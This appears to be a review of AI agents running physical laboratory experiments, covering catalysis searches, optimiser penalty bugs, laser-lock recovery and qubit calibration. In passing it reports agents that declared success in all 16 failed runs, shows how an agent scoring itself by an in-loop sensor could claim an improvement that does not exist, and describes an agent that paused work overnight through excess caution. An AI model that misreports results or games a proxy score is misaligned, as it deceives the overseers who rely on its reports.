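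But by batch 24 the model had also settled on a narrow range of recipes. Only 2 of its 320 proposals used the chemists' winning combination, which had nanoCOF4 instead of nanoCOF2. Running the model again from the same state would therefore have helped little, as with any restarts that begin near the same local optimum. GPT-5.1 did eventually use nanoCOF4, mixed with nanoCOF2, in the best recipe of its first run.

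The background files had a large effect on the model's first batch, which included SDS in 14 of 20 repeats with the files and 4 of 20 without them. The files contained a paper on nanoCOFs that used SDS, and the model drew on it in every repeat. When the model had to search the literature itself, it found that paper in only a quarter of the repeats, and in half of the repeats it found a different paper reporting that SDS harmed a similar catalyst. SDS was one of the most useful ingredients, and whether the model tested it early depended largely on which paper it read. Nobody continued the runs without files to see whether they would have caught up.

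### Batches that the search lost

Mistakes affected some of the Liverpool experiments. Batch 13 exactly repeated batch 12 because the model's data-analysis tool had failed. GPT-5.1 also treated the platinum salt as pure platinum. Platinum makes up only about 40% of the salt's mass, so the recipes contained much less of it than the model intended. Most of the repeats that attempted this calculation made the same error. More platinum later proved better, so the mistake probably slowed the search.

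A worse error came in batch 29 of the first run. The best recipe by then used 1.25 millilitres of platinum solution, but the model went back to the 0.5 millilitres that had been best under earlier conditions, which affected the remaining four batches. The researchers went back to the state before batch 30 and reran the four batches with a new prompt, but the model made the same mistake in two of them. In the second run, they had to restart the model's analysis in four of the ten batches. The model's results therefore depended partly on people reading the logs and stepping in.

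The hydrogen detector was also saturating, which went unnoticed for 20 batches. Under the original 60 minutes of light, it saturated at readings equivalent to about 60 micromoles per hour, but the best recipe from that stage produced 93 when the researchers measured it later. Its lead over weaker recipes therefore looked smaller than it was. A person could see the fault in the detector's raw output, where the peak had split in two, but the model received only the area of each peak. The model also couldn't change the exposure time, which, like the diode's voltage, set a ceiling but was never varied in the search. After 320 recipes, the researchers shortened the exposure to 15 minutes.

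The list of ingredients limited the search in the same way. The chemists noticed that the liquid changed visibly when it contained SDS, and later tried two related surfactants that were not on the list. One raised the output of the first stage's best recipe from 93 to 108, slightly more than the best recipe from the model's second run. GPT-5.1 could not have proposed this surfactant, and it could not see the vials, which might have suggested it.

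Yeow and colleagues gave the model one useful read-back, the amount of each ingredient the robot had actually dispensed. Liquid doses were almost always accurate, but 28% of the solid doses were wrong by at least one full step of the permitted amounts. Without the read-back, the model would have attributed some results to recipes the robot never made.

### Failed measurements recorded as 180 degrees

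A failed experiment uses up part of the budget, and it can do further harm if the software records it as a result. Möller and colleagues' agent had to find a mixture of water, ethanol and SDS whose droplets had a contact angle of 65 ± 1 degrees on a surface. The agent wrote a program to run a Bayesian optimiser, and whenever a measurement failed, the program recorded an angle of 180 degrees, the worst possible value.

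The optimiser's first failure was a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the platform could not make because its stock solutions allowed at most about 50%. The next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol.

A simplified Gaussian process with invented numbers shows how one false reading can steer an optimiser away from untested mixtures. Suppose the model initially predicts an angle of 75 degrees everywhere, and the correlation between two mixtures whose ethanol contents differ by d percentage points is exp(−d²/450). A false reading of 180 degrees at 60% ethanol raises the prediction elsewhere by 105 × exp(−d²/450). The predicted angle becomes 159 degrees at 50% ethanol, 118 at 40%, 89 at 30% and 78 at 20%. An optimiser searching for an angle of 65 degrees will therefore avoid the upper half of the range, although the false reading is the only measurement there.

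With the operator's approval, the agent lowered the ethanol limit to 50% and began a new search with the 13 valid measurements. Then two measurements failed at ethanol levels of 30% to 36%, close to the best results so far. The mixtures were fine, but the backlight had shifted slightly and the camera software could no longer find the edge of the droplet. The program recorded 180 degrees both times and again steered the search away from a promising region. The experimentalist found the cause but did not tell the agent during the search.

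When the agent reviewed the results, it identified the 180-degree rule as the fault. An impossible mixture should be treated as a constraint on the search, and a failed measurement of a possible mixture as missing data. The agent started a third search from the 18 valid measurements, with a program that would retry a failed measurement up to twice and then leave it out. The next five measurements all worked, and the best angle fell from 71.4 degrees at the start to 68.1. For one final experiment, the agent itself chose the highest possible ethanol content and the best SDS level so far, and measured 67.8 degrees.

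The search never reached 65 degrees, and the agent concluded that these two ingredients probably could not produce it. That seems reasonable, because the best result lay at the edge of the possible range. The best mixture was also next to the one that the program had first recorded as 180, so that penalty discouraged the search from exploring the region where the best mixture lay. Nobody ran the same search without this error, so its effect is unknown, and the final improvement of 0.3 degrees may be within the measurement noise. The mirror relay's score of −1,000,000 for a dark camera had a similar fault.

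A result that looks like a failure can also be correct. In Möller and colleagues' other physical experiment, the agent spent five days improving a light-driven chemical reaction, and the first run returned a yield of exactly zero. When the operator asked it to investigate, the agent found no peak in the raw spectrum where the product should appear and confirmed that the instrument had run normally. The zero was a real measurement and belonged in the optimiser's data.

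The agent raised the yield from 30%, the best of its six opening experiments, to 58.8% in 23 experiments. An earlier human-directed search on the same platform reached 70.9% in 50 experiments, or 63.9% with the same spending on materials. Two of the agent's runs gave no product, compared with 27 in the earlier search. Each search ran once, so the difference in yield may be partly luck. The agent also scored its first 20 experiments on both yield and economical use of materials, and the operator narrowed the goal to yield for only the last three.

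## Agents in working laboratories

Companies and research groups have also reported on agents that adjust equipment in laboratories used for other work. These reports cover conditions that short tests and simulators leave out, such as weeks of operation, people walking past the optics and unplanned faults. But groups whose agents failed have little reason to publish, so the published cases are probably better than typical ones. The people who built a system usually also decide whether it worked, and few of them count how often they stepped in.

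Several of these cases come from trials of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), Anthropic's specification for connecting agents to physical devices. Anthropic opened it as a research preview on 27 August 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026), only a "handful" of laboratories and manufacturers had early access. Their accounts appeared with the launch, when both they and Anthropic had an interest in good results.

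### A laser that looks locked

QuEra's quantum computers use lasers to control individual atoms, and the lasers must hold their frequency to about one part in a trillion. The light can settle into any of many separate frequencies, called modes, and two filters inside the laser, one coarse and one finer, select the right one. A piezo, an actuator that moves in tiny, smooth steps, makes the final adjustment, and feedback circuits correct the drift.

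A strong enough disturbance pushes the laser into a neighbouring mode. The feedback then holds the laser at the wrong frequency as steadily as it did at the right one, so the laser appears to be locked. This is the false-target condition described earlier.

Undoing the disturbance does not return the laser to its target mode, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the modes are 10 units apart on the scale of the coarse control, and the target is the mode at 0. The laser stays in its current mode until the control is at least 12 units away from that mode, then jumps to the mode nearest the control. A disturbance equivalent to moving the control to 13 puts the laser in the mode at 10. When the control returns to 0, it is only 10 units from that mode, so the laser stays there.

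To recover, the controller has to sweep past the target to −2, where the laser jumps to mode 0, and then return to 0. Sweeping beyond −12 would push the laser into the next wrong mode. A fine control with a range of one unit cannot cause the jump, so an agent that made only small adjustments would stay in the wrong mode.

The lock signal looks the same in both modes, so it cannot confirm the recovery either. QuEra's controller therefore reports success only when the lock signal is good and a separate measurement of the absolute wavelength matches the target.

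### Seven hundred faults and 43 surprises

Claude developed the recovery program on a testbed with about $0.7 million of equipment. *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the pilots by the Italian technology company noze, describes a four-step cycle, with a fresh instance of Claude for each step. One instance proposed a change, one wrote it into the program, one ran the program on the laser, and one read the log and decided what to try next. The cycle ran hundreds of times overnight.

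QuEra's staff wrote the earlier script, which went through the same steps every time. Claude turned it into a decision tree that reads the instruments first. If the frequency has barely moved, the program adjusts only one or two controls.

For the final test, QuEra caused seven kinds of fault 100 times each, including a blocked beam, vibration, electrical noise and jumps in frequency. The program had no information about which fault had occurred. The five failures in the 700 trials were all caused by the same equipment condition, so the interval given earlier for this success rate is probably too narrow. If all five occurred with one kind of fault, the success rate for that kind was 95%, with an interval of 89% to 98%.

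In all five failures, the program correctly reported that it had not recovered the lock. In Lopez and colleagues' cavity and relay tasks, however, the agents declared success in all 16 of their failed runs, probably because they had to judge success from a camera image, while QuEra's program compares a wavelength with a number.

The testbed stood in a room with ordinary foot traffic. During the weeks of the pilot, the laser spontaneously jumped to another mode 43 times and recovered automatically each time, so the true recovery rate is probably above 92%. This is in some ways better evidence than the 700 trials, because nobody chose the faults. It is less clear whether the program or the agent restored the laser. QuEra's post implies that the program did, while the company's press release, QuEra (2026), credits the agent. The program was still under development during the pilot, so some of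 the recoveries may belong to earlier versions.

Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds when the laser had kept its wavelength and 10 to 14 seconds after the largest jumps. QuEra estimates that an expert needs 5 to 10 minutes. No expert worked through the same 700 faults, but the gap is so large that a direct comparison would hardly change the conclusion.

### Where the 58% comes from

Press reports say the old script worked only 58% of the time. That figure comes from the case study QuEra wrote for Anthropic's website and does not appear in QuEra's post or press release. noze summarises the case study, and Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* also reflects it.

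| Figure | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 58%, in about 150 seconds | Success rate of the old script | noze, Digital Trends |
| 96%, in about 6 seconds | Success rate of Claude's program during development | noze, Digital Trends |
| 99.3% | Success rate in the 700-trial test | All of them |
| 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts | Remaining error inside the feedback loop, before and after Claude's tuning | noze, Digital Trends |
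| Five times less noise | Frequency noise after tuning | QuEra |
| Ten times less noise | The same kind of tuning at a second wavelength | QuEra |
| 58 to 21 kilohertz | Width of the laser's frequency spread, specialist's tuning against Claude's | QuEra |

The accounts do not give the number of trials behind the 58%, or make clear whether the old script faced the same faults as the new one. QuEra says four specialists spent two to three weeks on the old script, but noze says they spent several months. QuEra also spent weeks setting up the pilot with Claude. If the shorter estimate is right, the new program may not have saved much work the first time, though it is much more reliable than the old one.

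### Twelve parameters and an outside judge

QuEra next asked Claude to improve the laser lock, which depends on twelve interacting parameters of the feedback circuits. The agent measured the noise at all frequencies after every change. It made about 12,500 evaluations, and the software detected and reversed every setting that made the laser lose its lock. None of the evaluations made the laser jump to another mode.

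With the tuned settings, the lock held for about 19 hours unattended. It had previously dropped 1.6 times an hour, which would have meant about 30 drops in that time, so the improvement is real. But the test is too short to show how the lock would behave over several days, because a laser that dropped once every six hours on average would still have a 4% chance of getting through 19 hours without a drop.

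Feedback tuning needs an independent judge, because the sensor inside the loop can show an improvement that the laser does not have. Let x be the laser's error without feedback at some moment, n the sensor's own error, and G the strength of the correction. The circuit subtracts G times the sensor's reading, so the remaining error y satisfies y = x − G(y + n). Solving this gives

y = (x − Gn) / (1 + G), and a sensor reading of y + n = (x + n) / (1 + G).

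With x = 10, n = 1 and G = 99, the sensor reads 0.11, but the laser's actual error is −0.89. Raising G to 999 cuts the reading to 0.011, while the actual error grows slightly to −0.989. An agent that scored itself by this reading would report a tenfold improvement even though the laser was no better. Claude was optimising the measure that fell from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts, so that fall alone does not show how much the laser improved.

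QuEra made a sound comparison between Claude and a human specialist. The specialist tuned the same laser from scratch without seeing Claude's settings, and an instrument outside the feedback loop measured the laser under both sets of settings. The results were indistinguishable over most of the frequency range. At a resonance near 220 kilohertz, however, the specialist's settings made the laser noisier than it would have been with no lock. Claude's settings reduced the noise there about a thousandfold.

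By the same formula, feedback can also add noise. Corrections arrive late, and a delay of half a cycle reverses their effect, which makes G negative. At G = −0.9, the laser's error is ten times its value without feedback. At 220 kilohertz, a total delay of about 2.3 microseconds would be enough to reverse the corrections. QuEra does not say what caused this resonance, but it lay outside the range of the specialist's usual instruments.

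Claude's advantage therefore came largely from scoring the whole spectrum after every change. A conventional optimiser using the same score might do just as well with 12,500 evaluations and twelve parameters, but QuEra compared Claude only with one specialist's tuning.

In a single run at a second wavelength, the agent found new settings in one unattended night and passed all of QuEra's acceptance tests. The company describes this as working from scratch, but also says that the sensitivity maps, safety limits and calibrations from the first campaign made it possible.

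### Help that is hard to count

QuEra's engineers set the scope of the work and decided what counted as proof. Evgeny Ostroumov, who was responsible for the laser side, made the corrections mentioned earlier, when the agent was about to spend time on results that looked right but weren't. The number of corrections would be a better measure of Claude's ability than the finished program's 99.3%.

Claude was too cautious overnight. It often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it judged slightly risky, so some experiments sat paused until morning. The team preferred this to too little caution. Claude also could not diagnose physical faults, because it had access to the equipment only through software. The researchers who watched an agent misread a jammed microscope motor found a similar weakness.

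### Writing the hardware into the driver

The Model Hardware Standard is meant to give agents written information about hardware so that they don't have to guess. As Anthropic describes it, each device's driver offers simple commands, such as reading or setting a temperature. The user adds plain-language notes about things the code does not reveal, such as the weight of a robotic arm, or has an agent interview them and write the notes. The driver then generates a reference file listing what the device measures, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver enforces.

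In the test described in *I gave Claude a laser*, such a file could have supplied the voltage that Claude had to guess, and the driver could have rejected any current above a set maximum, a limit that a prompt cannot enforce. Someone has to know the right values, as with any limit set outside the prompt. Per-device limits also cannot catch every dangerous combination of individually safe settings.

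There are older standards for connecting laboratory instruments, including SiLA 2, which dates from 2018. According to noze, the new element in MHS is a device description written for a language model to read. At the end of August, Anthropic had not published the specification, so outsiders could not examine how the limits work or what they guarantee.

### Six blocked faults and a foaming sample

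Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used MHS to connect a liquid-dispensing robot, a plate reader, a robotic arm and several cameras. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the experiments. To test the safety checks, the researchers created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, a device that did not respond, and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved.

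This is useful evidence that the checks work for these kinds of faults, each of which a camera or status signal can reveal. Repeating the same six faults would probably add little, because a fixed check should give the same answer every time. Testing faults that the designers had not anticipated, and counting how often the system blocks a safe action, would be more informative.

The same agent also corrected a poor measurement. Its first experiment measured the response to a range of doses, but the top concentration of 200 micrograms per millilitre saturated the reader. A curve fitted to the data had an R² below 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and accepted the second result. GPT-5.1 had missed a saturated detector in the Liverpool catalysis experiment, but the software there gave it no measure like R² that would have exposed the problem.

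Genentech, a biotechnology company, had Claude choose how fast a robot should draw up water and a protein solution. Claude settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the thicker protein solution, and the company's experts considered both values reasonable. Claude also recovered by itself when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip.

Bubbles in the protein samples caused more trouble. They distorted the volumes and produced error messages, which Claude treated as software faults. It retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more foam. According to R&D World, people had to tell Claude that bubbles were the cause and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. It did so for the rest of the run, and the team saved the lesson as a reusable instruction.

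All of those retries were within the permitted range, so an enforced limit would not have stopped them. Feedback did not help either, because Claude was changing the pipetting settings when it needed to change the well. The agent received only error messages, and it might have done better with a picture. When a camera at Tetsuwan Scientific, another MHS partner, showed bubbles in a tube, the system there suggested spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge. The two set-ups differ too much to show whether a camera would have helped Claude, but a trial with and without one on the same foaming samples would be easy to run.

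A laboratory can also check an agent's proposed fix before carrying it out. In a demonstration by the automation company Automata (2026), someone had left a plate in the wrong slot. Claude diagnosed the problem and proposed a fix, which Automata's scheduling software assessed before replanning the run. Automata sells that software and describes only one example.

### Expert rules for a two-qubit gate

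Qubit calibration suits agents because it takes many short experiments, and a failed one rarely damages anything. *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by an Oxford-led team, describes k-agents, a system that turns written laboratory procedures into a series of stages, runs an experiment at each stage and has a model inspect the resulting plot. The researchers supplied example plots, an approach that also helped the strongest models in QCalEval.

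Researchers detuned one qubit by hand and gave a language-model system a document describing the usual calibration. An early measurement recorded too few oscillations to determine the qubit's frequency. The system detected this, repeated the measurement over a longer time and then found acceptable settings.

The harder task was to find a frequency and an amplitude for the microwave pulses that link two qubits. The agent searched for three hours, with a limit of 100 experiments and 20 frequencies, and found a working pair of 4,726 megahertz and an amplitude of 0.3049. The researchers could check its choices against a separate overnight scan of the possible settings, which the agent never saw.

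The researchers supplied much of the search strategy. They had written down what an experienced physicist does, which is to increase the amplitude or move closer to the qubit's own frequency after a success and do the reverse after a failure. They also specified the three frequency regions to explore. As with the guidance for the mirror tasks, the result does not show that the model would have found those rules itself. A short program with the same rules and an automatic test for success might have done as well. The search cost less than $5 in model fees.

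### A processor with 112 qubits

*Vibe Calibration* (2026) describes the largest test so far, by Xu, Han and colleagues at the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences and other institutions. Their agent, a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen3.6, calibrated 108 of the 112 qubits on a processor in 4.7 hours. The researchers estimate that an expert would need 18 to 24 hours.

They wrote expert knowledge into the system in three stages:

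1. On a device with a single qubit, an expert supervised every step, and a language model summarised the validated work as a set of written procedures called Skills.
2. On a 16-qubit device, the agent worked alone until it met an unfamiliar error. An expert then helped it find the cause, and the solution became part of the Skills.
3. On the 112-qubit device, the agent ran the finished Skills. If it had problems, the Skills went back to the second stage.

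The finished Skills are decision trees with numerical tests. For example, the agent may save a value only if the fitted curve has an R² above 0.9, and an oscillation must have at least ten points per cycle. If a qubit fails a test, the agent goes back to an earlier measurement. The model also trained on records of calibrations that experts had corrected. It therefore had almost everything an expert could write down about this kind of processor, but still had to decide how to proceed when a measurement went wrong.

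The third stage was designed to repeat until the Skills passed on the 112-qubit processor without help, so the successful 4.7-hour run came after any earlier revisions. The first attempt on a processor that the team had never used would give a better estimate of reliability. People also reconnected cables by hand during the first 1.2 hours of the run.

To check the agent's accuracy, an expert and the agent each calibrated the same 16 randomly chosen qubits. They agreed within measurement error on 14 of them (88%, exact 95% interval 62% to 98%). On the other two they chose different readout amplitudes, and the agent's choice gave slightly better results. The agent took 0.6 hours and the expert took 3.8. This timed comparison is better evidence of the speed-up than the estimate for the whole processor.

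Across the whole processor, qubits kept their phase, which quantum calculations depend on, for a median of only 7.9 microseconds with the agent's settings, compared with 14.4 with the expert's. The agent obtained a valid value for this time for 102 qubits, and the expert for 110.

Xu and colleagues attribute the shorter times to the agent's choice of magnetic flux. The expert tuned each qubit to its sweet spot, the flux at which the qubit's frequency is highest and small fluctuations in flux hardly affect it, while the agent stopped nearby. If the frequency falls with the square of the distance from the sweet spot, for example, a fluctuation of 0.1 changes the frequency by 0.01 at the sweet spot but by 0.41 at a distance of 2.

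The researchers attribute this nearly twofold gap between the agent and the expert to the choice of operating point, not to a defect in the qubits. The 16-qubit comparison had not detected the gap (p = 0.42). The tests written into the Skills may explain the choice. They require the decay curve to fit well but don't check how long the decay takes, so an agent could pass every test with a poor flux setting. Adding a minimum decay time, or a rule to try flux values on either side, would be a simple fix.

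The team also gave its models a new Skill for a different 16-qubit chip. The model used in the main experiment read and followed it in all six trials. Another model, built on the same base model but trained on different data, sometimes went back to the old procedure and even the old parameter values. Both smaller models failed outright. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on its own records therefore needs to check that the model reads the new chip's values instead of recalling the old chip's.

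General-purpose models now do similar work from written instructions alone. OpenAI describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked on an uncalibrated six-qubit chip of a type that the research group EQuS makes routinely. A researcher, Yankelevich, supplied instructions for running and judging each measurement and the chip's design targets. The targets gave the model a starting guess for each qubit, so it did not have to search the whole range. An informative next test would give it slightly wrong targets.
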